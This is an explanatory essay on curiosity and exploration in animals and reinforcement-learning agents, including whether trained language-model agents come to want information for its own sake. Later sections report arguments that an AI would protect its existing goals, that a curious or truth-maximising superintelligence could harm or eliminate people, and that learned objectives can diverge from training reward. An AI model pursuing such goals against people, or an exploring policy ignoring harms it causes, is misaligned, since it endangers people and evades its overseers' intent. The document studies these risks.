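4. It falls below a small threshold η (eta) after the animal has met the same observation enough times.

The threshold represents boredom. Without it, an animal might stare forever at something like the random flicker of an untuned television, which is always new but contains nothing to learn.

Peterson and Verstynen then make two conjectures. One is that information and reward are equally important for survival. The other is that curiosity is enough to solve every problem of exploration in which learning is possible. In the simple form they use in simulations, the animal compares what it last gained of each and exploits if

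Rₜ₋₁ ≥ Eₜ₋₁ − η

where R is reward. Otherwise it explores. Suppose η is 0.01 and a bee has just gained 0.2 in nectar and 0.5 in information. It explores, because 0.2 is less than 0.49. As it gets to know the flowers, E falls. Once E drops to 0.21, the bee goes back to the flower it believes is best. It never moves at random, because when it explores it always takes the action from which it expects to learn most.

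They prove that choosing whichever motive offers more is optimal, but only for an objective of their own, the sum over time of

max( Eₜ, Rₜ )

This sum counts only the larger of the two amounts at each step. An action that brings 0.5 of information and 0.5 of reward scores no higher than one that brings 0.5 of information and no reward, though most animals would surely be better off with both. The rule also needs a common scale for information and reward. A drink of 0.2 ml scores lower than 0.5 units of information, but the same drink measured as 200 microlitres scores far higher. The theory's only basis for setting this scale is the conjecture that information and reward are equally important. Peterson and Verstynen acknowledge that they have performed a sleight of hand, since they replaced an unsolvable problem with a related one that they could solve.

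### How the curious agent performed

They compared their agent with seven others on a range of slot-machine problems. One of the seven chose at random and another learned only from reward. The other five added exploration bonuses to the reward, including one based on the same measure of information. In the simplest problem, the best of four arms paid out 80 per cent of the time and the others 20 per cent. In the sparsest, the best of ten arms paid out 2 per cent of the time and the others 1 per cent. The largest problem had 121 arms.

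The curious agent collected about as much reward as the best of the other agents, or slightly more. It had a large advantage in only one problem, in which the best arm got worse over the first 20 trials before it recovered. The other agents did little better than random choice on that problem, presumably because the early losses led them to avoid that arm. In a separate task, agents searched a grid for 20 targets that gave off a scent. The curious agent and one with an information bonus both learned to collect the maximum reward, but the curious agent learned to do so sooner.

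It also did much better than its rivals when the researchers chose every agent's settings at random. This is useful for an animal, which cannot tune itself for each new problem. But the result depends partly on the ranges the settings came from. The boredom threshold was always below 0.01, which is small compared with a reward of 1. The setting that controls how randomly most of the rivals behave could be anything from 0.001 to 1,000, so the rivals were far more likely to get an extreme value.

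The fairest comparison is with the agent that added the same measure of information to its reward. Unlike the curious agent, it combined the two motives and chose its actions partly at random. Any advantage the curious agent had over it could therefore come from not acting randomly instead of from keeping the motives separate. None of the rival agents calculated the value of information, so the simulations do not show that a reward-seeker that plans well would do worse than the curious agent.

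The scoring raises a deeper objection to treating curiosity as a separate objective. The researchers judged every agent on these problems by the reward it collected, so a good score shows that curiosity is an effective means to reward. We would expect the same result if evolution had built in curiosity because it led to food. In terms of the optimal reward problem, E is part of an internal reward that performs well by an outside standard.

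Other simulations cast doubt on the conjecture that one form of curiosity is enough. *Merits of curiosity* (2024) compared six intrinsic rewards in simulated agents, including novelty, surprise and information gain. The best reward depended heavily on the structure of the environment and on whether the goal was to explore it, model it accurately or visit every part of it equally often. Peterson and Verstynen intend E to generalise earlier measures of curiosity, but in their main simulations E was a form of information gain, only one of the six rewards.

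### People explore more when they can use what they learn

In 2014, Robert Wilson and four co-workers tested whether people explore more when they will have more chances to use what they learn. They had people play pairs of slot machines and dictated the first four plays of each game, which could leave a player knowing more about one machine than the other. The player then had either one free choice or six. On the first free choice, people chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices than when they had only one. If exploration served only learning, the number of choices should not have mattered.

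The value of information predicts this difference because it is zero on a player's last choice, but the measure E does not, because one play changes a player's memory by the same amount however many remain. People also chose more randomly when they had six choices left, whereas Peterson and Verstynen predict that exploration involves no randomness.

Peterson and Verstynen could reply that people become bored sooner when there is little left to learn. They cite experiments by Geana and Daw in which changing what people expected to learn later also changed how bored they said they were. If a player with one choice left has a higher boredom threshold, the rule would make that player explore less. But the threshold would then depend on how useful the information will be, which the theory was meant to leave out. Peterson and Verstynen have not yet worked out how an animal should set its threshold,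 and call this their next problem.

The experiment doesn't show that people explore only for later reward. Monkeys and mice give up reward for information they cannot use, so a theory in which all exploration serves expected reward misdescribes behaviour. So does a theory in which usefulness makes no difference. Most likely, animals have a built-in taste for information, and people, at least, can adjust how far they follow it when they see whether the information will be useful. *A reward-learning framework* describes another intermediate position, which treats gaining knowledge as a kind of reward learning but gives it features that learning from extrinsic reward lacks.

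### Where a disagreement with the evolutionary account remains

The claim that curiosity is unlearned fits an instrumental evolutionary origin, since the evolutionary argument predicts a built-in reward for exploring. Curiosity could also have separate brain circuits and still have this origin, just as hunger and thirst depend on different signals from the body but both help keep the animal alive. Peterson and Verstynen cite a history of the brain by Paul Cisek in which the circuits for exploring and exploiting evolved separately, and the exploration circuits of early animals received no input from those that regulate the body's needs. If that is right, curiosity is very old and has long been independent of hunger, but natural selection could still have preserved it because it led animals to food.

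Curiosity can be a separate objective for the animal and still have evolved because it serves another end. Peterson and Verstynen justify curiosity by its benefits, such as better models of the world, the discovery of changes in it and recovery from injury. Their conjecture that information and reward are equally important also refers to survival. But if survival is the standard, information and reward are both means to it, and the amount of information that makes up for a missed meal will differ between a starving animal and a well-fed one.

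The idea that curiosity is a drive in its own right conflicts with the evolutionary account only if information has value apart from its consequences for the animal or its ancestors. Peterson and Verstynen come close to this view when they define the value of information without regard to usefulness or even truth. They accept that, on their theory, learning a falsehood always has positive value, and they point out that people eagerly seek out fiction and conspiracy theories. The evolutionary account can also explain this behavior. If people evolved to find the usual signs of useful information rewarding, they will sometimes seek out information that has those signs but isn't useful.

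They also argue that information and reward are not interchangeable, because a rat that shares a potato chip has less left for itself, while a student who shares an idea still has all of it. The difference is real, but it does not make information a separate end. For example, two travellers could share a map without either losing it, and both could want it only to find water.

The two accounts make different predictions about facts that change memory equally but differ in how such facts have been useful in the past. If E measures curiosity correctly, an animal should be equally curious about a new sound that resembles a predator and one that resembles nothing in its ancestors' lives. The evolutionary account predicts more interest in the predator-like sound. To test this, researchers would have to match the two sounds for how much they change the animal's memory. Peterson and Verstynen think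 recording from memory circuits would be enough to measure that change, without decoding what the circuits store.

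## Exploration that arises without an exploration reward

An outer search can make an agent explore without rewarding it for exploring. In the optimal reward problem, the search varies the reward r and keeps the agent A fixed. The search can instead keep r equal to the objective reward and vary A until it finds an agent that tries unfamiliar things because doing so earns more reward over its lifetime.

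### Learning how to learn

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) present versions of this idea. Both train a recurrent network on a long series of related tasks, such as slot machines with different odds. At each step, the network receives its last action and the reward that followed. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly changes the network's weights to increase its total reward per task. The network's memory lasts for a whole task and resets before the next one. After training, the weights are frozen, but the network still improves during each new task because it now learns through changes in its memory.

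The ten-pull slot machine, with its safe arm A and all-or-nothing arm B, shows why such a network explores. A policy-gradient algorithm credits the first pull with the total reward from all ten pulls. If the network already chooses well based on earlier results, it averages 7.7 in games where it tries arm B first and 6.0 in games where it stays with arm A. Training therefore makes a first pull of arm B more likely, even though that pull earns 0.1 less on average than a pull of arm A.

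Wang and colleagues tested whether a network would learn to give up reward for information. Each game had eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount identified the best arm, so 0.2 meant the second arm. On the first pull, the eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average, while any other arm paid 1.4 on average. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, earning an average of 20.55 per game. An agent that tried the other arms one by one until it found the best would average 11.

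Wang and colleagues did include one incentive to explore during training, a term that favoured random actions. In the slot-machine experiments, they gradually reduced it to zero. The finished network explored without it, but may have needed it at first to learn that exploring was worthwhile.

Another of their experiments copied one that Harlow published in 1949, in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food. With practice, the monkeys learned to choose correctly from the second trial on, whichever object they had tried first. The network learned to do the same with pairs of pictures it had never seen before, though even with the best settings, only 43 per cent of training runs reached this level.

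### How close the learned strategy comes to the ideal

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises its expected reward under a prior over tasks. If researchers sample the training tasks from that same prior, the average reward maximised in training is an estimate of this expected reward. A network with enough memory should therefore learn to act like the Bayes-optimal agent, provided training fully succeeds.

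In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked this on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the ideal behaviour. Ten were prediction tasks and four were two-armed slot machines, all lasting 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the ideal agents.

The researchers also compared what the two kinds of agent keep in memory. To predict a biased coin, an ideal agent needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. They could translate a network's memory into the ideal agent's, but could not always do the reverse accurately. They suspect the networks also store details an ideal agent would discard, such as the order of the heads and tails.

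The match is less close on larger problems. Duan and colleagues compared their network with the Gittins index, a method that gives the Bayes-optimal choice for independent arms when a game has no fixed end. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, the network averaged a total reward of 6.7 and the Gittins index 6.6. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network averaged 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7. The same kind of network did as well as the Gittins index when trained to imitate it, so the network was capable of the better strategy, but the outer training had failed to find it.

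They also compared the network with an agent that received an exploration bonus for actions it had rarely tried. The test used randomly generated worlds with ten states and five actions, and each episode lasted ten steps. The table gives the average total reward.

| Episodes in each world | Trained network | Agent with exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| 25 | 445.7 | 427.8 |
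| 50 | 936.1 | 917.8 |
| 75 | 1,428.8 | 1,422.6 |
| 100 | 1,913.7 | 1,935.1 |

The network did better in short lives, probably because it stopped exploring sooner. Each world has 140 unknown quantities, far too many to estimate in ten episodes. In the longest lives, the bonus did slightly better. Duan and colleagues think this is because the outer training problem gets harder as lives get longer.

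### Removing the conditions for exploration

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, proposed three conditions under which an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore. Its environment must repeat, so that what it learns early stays useful. The agent must have enough memory to use what it learned, and its training must credit actions with rewards that come much later.

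To test these conditions, they fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.2, with a form of Q-learning. The model estimated the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. One task was a three-armed slot machine, where each pull was an episode. The other was Frozen Lake, a grid with holes in it, where an agent that reaches the goal in t steps receives a reward of 1/t. Each environment lasted a random number of episodes, except in one version where it changed after every episode. In the table, an agent that acts at random scores 0 and an agent that already knows what to do scores 1. Memory length is in tokens, the small units into which the model divides its record.

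| Version | Slot machine | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| All three conditions (30 episodes on average, 1,024 tokens) | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| Environment lasts 3 episodes on average | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| Environment always lasts 1 episode | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Memory of 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| Memory of 32 tokens | −0.052 | not reported |
| No credit for reward in later episodes | little changed | 0.408 |

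Without repetition or memory, the agents did no better than chance. The scores measure how much reward an agent collects, so they are limited evidence about how much it explores. An agent that forgets what it finds will score badly however much it explores, and if a slot machine changes after every pull, even a perfect learner would gain nothing from exploring. The results show that exploring cannot increase the reward under these conditions, which is a good reason to expect that training will not produce it.

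In the third result, which surprised Rentschler and Roberts, their slot-machine agent explored even though its training counted only the next payment. Such an agent should act like the short-sighted gambler and never try arm B. They suggest that it does something like *Thompson sampling*, an old method in which an agent draws a random guess at each arm's value from its beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest guess. In the ten-pull problem, half the time a Thompson sampler guesses that arm B pays 1, so it soon tries that arm. It averages 7.5, close to the best possible 7.7, without looking ahead.

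On this explanation, the model's value estimates vary with small details of its recent history, and this variation acts like a random guess. The agent's choices were erratic at first and became more consistent with experience, which fits this explanation. But the same pattern would appear if the arms' estimated values merely started close together, so that small errors decided between them. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have no theory to support their explanation. If their explanation is correct, the exploration was a lucky side effect of noise, since the training gave the agent no credit for what exploring earned it later.

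In Frozen Lake, where an agent has to plan a route, credit for later episodes did make a clear difference. The agents in both tasks also had an advantage in training. They learned from records of random actions, which already contained plenty of exploration, so they never had to start exploring by themselves.

### When training teaches an agent not to explore

An agent that learns from its own behaviour may give up exploring before it can benefit from it. Suppose a network tries arm B on the first of its ten pulls, and then picks the better arm on a fraction c of the other nine. Its average total is

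3.2 + 4.5c

If c is 1, the total is 7.7. If the network chooses at random, c is 0.5 and the total is 5.45, less than the 6.0 from always pulling arm A. Trying arm B is better only if c is above about 0.62. An untrained network has a lower c than that, so training can teach it to avoid arm B. The network then gets no practice at using what arm B reveals.

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, showed that networks trained by the RL² method can fail to learn to explore when exploring means giving up immediate reward. In their slot machine, the first arm always gave a reward of 0.5 and the others gave 0 on average, though some gave much more. Four of five RL² networks learned to pull only the first arm, and so earned exactly 50 in 100 pulls. The average over all five was 56.1, while Thompson sampling earned 123.3. RL² did well when they reduced the first arm's reward to 0,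 which removed the sacrifice. In a maze where most objects carried a penalty, all five RL² agents learned to spin on the spot. They found that longer training did not help.

A novelty reward during training did not solve the problem either. HyperX, which adds such a reward and gradually phases it out, averaged 0.07 in the maze, where the best possible score is at most 0.64. Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, averaged 0.47 there and 127.7 on the slot machine. It trains one policy to get as much reward as it can and another to explore in ways that help the first get more reward afterwards. Once both are trained, the agent explores for a fixed number of episodes and then switches to the first policy.

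First-Explore therefore brings back a separate reward for exploring, but bases it on how useful the discoveries are instead of how new they are. The method also has a safety problem, because the exploring policy ignores the penalties it incurs. Norman and Clune give the example of a robot chef that endangers people while it experiments with a recipe.

A different failure occurs if the training tasks never reward an early sacrifice. If every slot machine in training allowed only one pull, arm A would always be the right choice, and the network would not learn to try arm B in longer games. Norman and Clune suspect that AdA, a DeepMind agent that adapts to new tasks about as fast as people do, may have this kind of weakness. Its developers reported that it always maximised its reward in the current episode, so it may do well only on tasks that don't require giving up reward in one episode to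 earn more in the next.

Wang and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of training tasks matters. They trained some networks on two-armed bandits in which the arms' reward probabilities always summed to 1. Pulling either arm then gives information about both, so the network never needs to pull the arm that looks worse. These networks did badly on bandits with independent arms. They may have acted as if the arms were still linked, or they may never have learned to pull a worse-looking arm to gain information. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

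### Searching for the learning rule

In all these experiments, people designed the algorithm that trained the network, but they can also use an outer search to look for one. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* introduced a search for a complete learning rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. A rule found this way need not use a value function, although most reinforcement learning methods do.

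*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) took this approach further. Satinder Singh, who helped pose the optimal reward problem, was a coauthor. The search changed the learning rule rather than the reward, and the rule it found makes agents predict things that no one had specified. Some of these predictions anticipate large rewards, and others anticipate the future *entropy* of the agent's policy, a measure of how random its choices will be.

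The second kind of prediction could help exploration, since an agent that can tell when its behaviour is about to become too predictable could try something new. However, the agent may make this prediction without using it to explore. Researchers could test this by removing the prediction and checking whether the agent explores less, or by trying the rule on tasks like Norman and Clune's, where exploring requires giving up early reward.

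### An inherited reward or an inherited learner

An exploration reward is usually much easier to find than a learned strategy. Sutton's bonus has one constant, and the reward for Sorg's worm-hunting bird had two weights. Wang and colleagues' network learned to play a two-armed slot machine over two million pulls (20,000 games of 100 pulls each). Learning a strategy also requires someone to supply a suitable range of training tasks.

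A reward is also easier to transfer, because each agent still learns for itself how to obtain it. This is why Zheng and colleagues' learned reward still helped when they swapped the effects of an agent's actions, while RL² did badly. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) singles out Alet and colleagues' search for curiosity programs because the programs work across very different tasks.

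A learned strategy can adapt better than a fixed novelty bonus to the kind of task it was trained on. In the eleven-armed game, a novelty bonus would be the same for every arm at the start, although only one arm reveals where the best payment is. A learned strategy can also account for how much time is left. Wang and colleagues' slot-machine networks received the number of the current pull, so they could learn not to explore on the last one, when a fixed bonus would still encourage exploration. The extra training is therefore most worthwhile for an agent that will face many similar tasks, and a simple reward is safer when the tasks are unknown.

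Animals face both situations, so evolution may have used both solutions. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a 2018 proposal by Wang and colleagues that the prefrontal cortex works like one of these recurrent networks. Their model reproduced a range of findings about the brain. If they are right, an animal's rewards slowly train this network over many tasks, and the network then learns each new task quickly. Evolution would only have to build in the rewards and a brain that can learn a strategy from them.

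An inherited reward for exploring might help such a brain develop its own strategy. Like the untrained network, a young animal cannot yet make good use of what it discovers, so if it learned only from food and safety, it might learn not to explore. A built-in reward could keep it exploring until it had learned to use its discoveries. This idea is speculative, and HyperX's poor results show that a reward for novelty is not always enough. But it would fit the findings that infant monkeys explore within days of birth and that people explore more when they have more choices left. If the idea is right, animals should rely on the built-in reward most when they are young, and adults should explore less in the kinds of places where they have seldom found anything useful.

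## Whether trained agents come to want information for its own sake

Suppose a language model trained to repair software always reads a project's documentation before it changes any code. It may expect the documentation to help with the repair, which would make information an instrumental goal. It may read out of habit, because reading first often preceded success in training, without predicting what it will gain. Or it may have a terminal goal of knowing how the project works, in which case it would read even if no repair depended on it.

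An observer who only watches the agent open the file cannot tell these three cases apart, but they differ in what would change the behaviour. An agent that reads to make the repair should stop if it learns that the documentation describes a different program. A habit depends on familiar cues, so it may continue in that case but disappear if the documentation is somewhere unusual. An agent that wants to know how the project works would look for another way to find out. One agent can also combine all three, as a person may read the newspaper for work, from routine and out of interest, though none of this implies that the agent feels anything.

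### What an exploration bonus leaves open

If the company had given the agent an exploration bonus for every new file it opened, the agent might still not have acquired a terminal goal of finding information. Sorg's worm-hunting bird did acquire such a goal, because it planned by consulting its reward function and so pursued whatever that function rewarded. A language model usually has no such function to consult. Training uses the reward to adjust the model's weights, and the finished model acts without receiving any reward. Alex Turner made this point in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, arguing that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, which need not be a computation that aims at reward.

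The policy-gradient update depends only on the total return, so it leaves open whether the agent comes to want information for its own sake. Suppose a successful repair earns 1 and opening a new file earns a bonus of 0.2. Opening a useless new file then adds 0.2 to the return. Without the bonus, opening a file that raises the chance of a successful repair by 20 percentage points also adds 0.2 on average. Training strengthens the action equally in both cases. The bonus does make some outcomes more likely, since an agent that earns it for every new file has less reason to learn which files are useful. But the agent could still learn a habit of opening files, a taste for new ones, or a belief that they tend to help.

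What a language model is rewarded for can matter surprisingly little. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 finding that some models got better at mathematics even when the reward was spurious. The training seems to have brought out ways of reasoning that the models had already learned in *pretraining*, their initial training on large amounts of text. An agent could also come to value information for its own sake without a bonus for seeking it. Recurrent networks can learn to explore from task reward alone, but their behaviour does not show whether they have come to value information in this way.

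### The case that curiosity is not convergent

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay by Yudkowsky and Soares in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, is about whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would be curious. A trait is convergent if very different minds would all tend to acquire it. The essay starts from the premise that the useful part of curiosity is getting valuable information, and that the delight people take in discovery is only one way to make this happen.

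Yudkowsky and Soares's next premise is that a mind can get the same results by estimating the value of information. One might object that no estimate would lead anyone to dig up an odd patch of ground that happens to hide treasure. They reply that people's sense that such ground is worth checking comes from past cases in which looking proved useful. Another mind could learn from the same cases and adopt a policy of always investigating strange noises, and of checking odd ground when this takes little effort. It could then revise the policy as results came in.

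Engineers have already built simple agents of this kind. *Value of Information* (2026) describes a language-model agent that decides whether to ask a person a question by estimating how much the answer would improve its final action.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a capable agent without a drive to find things out has no reason to add one. They imagine an AI that wants only to make tiny titanium cubes. It may correctly predict that it would enjoy being curious, but it also predicts that it would use resources on its curiosity and make fewer cubes, so it doesn't add the drive. Similarly, a chess player does better to protect pawns when doing so helps win the game than to become fond of them.

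Finally, they suggest that an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with a calculation, because a drive wastes effort on things like useless puzzle games. This is the weakest step, because the titanium-cube example implies that an agent protects the goals it already has. If knowing things is one of an agent's terminal goals, removing that goal would leave it knowing less, which it would currently count as a loss. It would have a clear reason to make the change only if its curiosity served other goals or interfered with goals it cared about more. Yudkowsky and Soares partly allow for this, since they expect the pressure towards efficiency to act on AIs that do not already prefer to pursue information in an emotional way.

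The argument therefore gives a good reason to think a capable agent would not acquire curiosity later, but a weaker reason to think it would lose curiosity it already had. Much then depends on what the agent acquires in training. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values, as humans did, and that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about information. They think a superintelligence would most likely rely on pure calculation rather than a drive for information, though they don't consider this guaranteed. They are more confident that any such drive would differ from the human kind.

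### Ends for agents that cannot calculate

Trained agents, like animals, cannot work out the value of every piece of information. Training might therefore lead them to pursue rough proxies for that value as ends in themselves, as evolution seems to have done with animals.

Falk Lieder made a version of this argument in a discussion of the economist Robin Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025). Hanson had objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that an AI's training tells us little about what it will eventually want. He thought their argument proved too much, because it would apply equally to human descendants changed by selection or culture. Lieder argued that any bounded agent optimised by selection or training should have detectors for important subgoals. These detectors can check only a few features, so similar stimuli will also set them off, as artificial sweeteners set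 off the human taste for sugar. A detector for useful information might therefore respond to any unfamiliar file. Erich Grunewald replied that the theory works for sweeteners but could hardly have predicted chess, poetry or monasticism.

Evan Hubinger and four co-workers had given a more formal account in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They argued that training can produce a model that itself searches for good plans, judging them by its own objective. Limits on the model's size and computing time favour objectives that are simple and quick to check. For example, a child needs to know far less to avoid pain than to work out how a stubbed toe affects the spread of its genes.

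However, an agent's limits explain why it would use shortcuts, but not why it would value them as ends. An agent can store "read the documentation first" as a habit, which is simpler than a goal because it requires no planning. A goal becomes more useful when information is in a different place each time and the agent has to find a new way to reach it. If this is right, long and varied tasks are more likely than narrow ones to produce agents that pursue information for its own sake.

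### How far training resembles evolution

The boundedness argument relies on a comparison with evolution, and researchers disagree about how close the comparison is. Evolution could not correct an animal's individual choices, so it produced built-in rewards that the animal could learn from. Gradient training adjusts the agent's behaviour directly after each batch of attempts, so it can strengthen a useful search for information without first giving the agent an internal reward for searching.

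Quintin Pope and Alex Turner compare AI training with learning during a human life in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). On their theory, each reward strengthens whatever considerations were active when it arrived, and the learner ends up with many drives that particular situations trigger. A trained agent might then want information when it works with code but not elsewhere. Such a drive would be more flexible than a habit but narrower than a general love of knowledge.

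Steven Byrnes also compares training with lifetime learning in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), but in his comparison the designer takes the place of evolution. If a future system learns as a brain does, people will have to write its built-in rewards. They may find that it learns well only with a reward for curiosity, in which case they would be giving it that drive deliberately.

In *The Selfish Machine*, quoted in the same discussion of Hanson's essay, Maarten Boudry compares AI development with the domestication of dogs. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, much as companies decide which models to develop and release. A company could train its agents to stop wasting time on useless information, but only if it noticed the problem. A desire for information that barely hurt performance during testing might survive.

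Language models also differ from young animals in what they know at the start. An infant monkey has to explore before it can learn that exploring is useful. A model that has read countless accounts of people fixing software already has evidence that reading documentation helps, so it has less need for curiosity. But the same text also describes many people who value knowledge for its own sake, and a model could learn to imitate them, a route to curiosity that evolution did not have.

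### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in 2023, he proposed curiosity as a way to make AI safe. He expected that an AI trying to understand the universe would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that being interesting does not protect anyone. Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and the flies usually fare badly as a result. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also learn what it wanted from simulations and then turn to something else, as animals do once a thing is familiar.

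Alexander also doubted that anyone could give an AI this goal. If developers rewarded every action that seemed curious, they might get an AI that uncovered Mayan cities in Guatemala, sent probes to the moons of Neptune and passed every test of curiosity. But it might have learned to want complete knowledge of every atom in the solar system, which would be easiest to achieve if the solar system were empty. If it preferred whatever was most complex, it might like random noise better than people. A reward for learning progress could make noise less attractive, because an agent can't get better at predicting noise, but it would not solve the wider problem that many different goals produce the same behaviour in training.

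xAI went on to build general-purpose assistants under the name Grok. By 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares were answering a version of the plan that relied on love of truth. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they argue that a superintelligence that cared about truth above all else would be lethal, because happy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths. A forum reply, *maximal curiousity is not useful*, adds that making an AI maximally curious would be about as hard as giving it good values. Alexander thought understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but not enough to make it safe.

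### Novelty and progress rewards in language models

Researchers now reward novelty when they train language models. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) list six methods that reward a model for some internal signal as well as, or instead of, correct answers. One method, CDE, gives a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability. Yang and colleagues object that a model could earn this kind of bonus with incoherent text. Another method, MERCI, estimates how often the model has reasoned in a similar way before and penalises repetition. Yang and colleagues found no study that compared the methods on a shared benchmark.

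Researchers disagree about whether to reward uncertainty or confidence. One of the six methods, INTUITOR, rewards a model only for its own certainty. Yu and colleagues explain that some researchers think pretrained models already have most of the knowledge they need and fail mainly through indecision. Others think rewarding confidence makes a model settle too early on familiar strategies.

Even methods that reward novelty may have little to do with wanting information. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos et al., 2026) points out that CDE measures novelty in the model's own output, not in how its environment responds. A model can write an unusual proof without learning anything about the world, so CDE would most naturally produce a preference for unusual answers.

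Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, reward progress instead. After each attempt at a task, the agent looks back and estimates the fraction φ of the subtasks it completed. It then receives a bonus of

max( 0, φ − Φ )

where Φ is the highest average success rate that earlier groups of attempts reached on that task. If that rate is 0.4 and the agent completes 0.7 of the subtasks, the bonus is 0.3, even if the attempt as a whole fails. In a simulated online shop, for instance, the agent can earn something for finding the right product without managing to buy it. RetroAgent beat GRPO, a widely used training method, by 18.3 per cent on household tasks and by 27.1 per cent on the puzzle game Sokoban. Some of this gain may come from the written lessons that the agent also stored and reused.

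This bonus rewards progress toward finishing a task, which is not the same as learning something. It also need not fade with repetition, because Φ records complete successes. If every attempt at a task fails, Φ stays at zero and the same partial result can earn the same bonus each time. An agent that came to value what this bonus rewards would value subgoals more than knowledge.

### Measurements of curiosity

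Several researchers have measured curiosity by the questions a model asks. *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) scores whether a model responds to a plain statement, such as one about football rituals in Brazil, with an information-seeking question. In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues sorted the questions that assistants asked in four public collections of conversations. They classed between 17 and 28 per cent as curiosity-oriented, such as questions about the user's assumptions. Many of the rest served to keep the conversation going or to get details of the task.

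Borah and colleagues make no claim about inner states, and their categories would not support one. A question about the user's assumptions may serve to make the user think, whether or not the model has any interest in the answer. Many of the conversations are also with models that are now old, and in one of the four collections, people wrote the assistant's part.

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) put the complete solution to a task where the agent was likely to come across it, then measured how often the agent used it. In Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working directory. Agents came across it in 79 to 81 per cent of runs but opened or used it in only 37 to 50 per cent. In AppWorld, agents handle email and calendars, and a notice told them that a certain command would return the complete solution.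 The model gpt-oss-120b saw this notice in 97.5 per cent of runs but used the command in only 0.5 per cent.

Engländer and colleagues conclude that these agents lack "environmental curiosity". But the solution was about the most useful information an agent could have found, so the result is also evidence against skill in seeking information as a means to other goals. Habit explains much of the pattern. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to use a solution they had found, perhaps because they went straight to editing. A model trained narrowly on AppWorld succeeded there on its first attempt more often than one trained more broadly (44.2 against 34.5 per cent), but it used the solution in fewer runs (3.7 against 6.3 per cent). In Terminal-Bench, more reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's use of the solution from 11 to 37 per cent. A weakness of the experiment is that an agent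 that considered the solution cheating would also leave it unused. The experiment also did not test the strongest models of 2026.

*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives a clearer example of habit. When the researchers replaced the task description with a row of x's, the model Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that no goal was stated. It then inferred from an earlier click that someone wanted grey curtains and chose to buy them, although the missing task description was the most useful information it could have requested.

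Amayuelas and colleagues argue that existing language-model agents do not explore curiously, because their weights stay fixed while they work. In their view, a curious agent must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions by how much it expects to learn, and keep what it learned after the original observations have left its short-term memory. For example, a curious agent studying a new material would maintain competing hypotheses and run the experiment that best distinguishes between them.

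The claim about fixed weights is open to doubt, because recurrent networks with frozen weights can learn a new task through changes in their memory and explore it almost ideally. Amayuelas and colleagues leave open whether a language model can do something similar within its context. Their definition also doesn't establish whether an agent has information as a goal in itself. An agent could meet all four conditions because its task required good predictions, then lose interest in the material once the task was done.

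### Tests that would separate the three

To find out why an agent seeks information, an experimenter has to change what the information is useful for and keep everything else the same. The table shows what to expect in three such tests.

| Test | Information serves the task | Trained habit | Terminal goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A price on useless information | Refuses to pay | May pay if the situation looks familiar, however little it would learn | Pays up to a limit, and more for a fuller answer |
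| A last step with no future | Stops seeking | Continues if the cues are the same | Continues |
| Information stops being useful | Stops once it knows this | Continues for a while, but only by the usual route | Continues, and finds a new route if the usual one closes |

The price an agent will pay for information could show whether it wants that information for its own sake. In the slot machine example, arm A pays 0.6 and arm B pays all or nothing. Suppose the agent can pay to learn what arm B pays. Before the last pull, knowing this raises its average winnings from 0.6 to 0.8. An agent that cares only about winnings should therefore pay up to 0.2 for the answer before the last pull and nothing afterwards, when it can no longer use it. If the agent also valued knowing the answer at 0.05, it should pay up to 0.25 before the pull and 0.05 afterwards. Finding the same extra amount in both conditions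 would be good evidence of a terminal goal.

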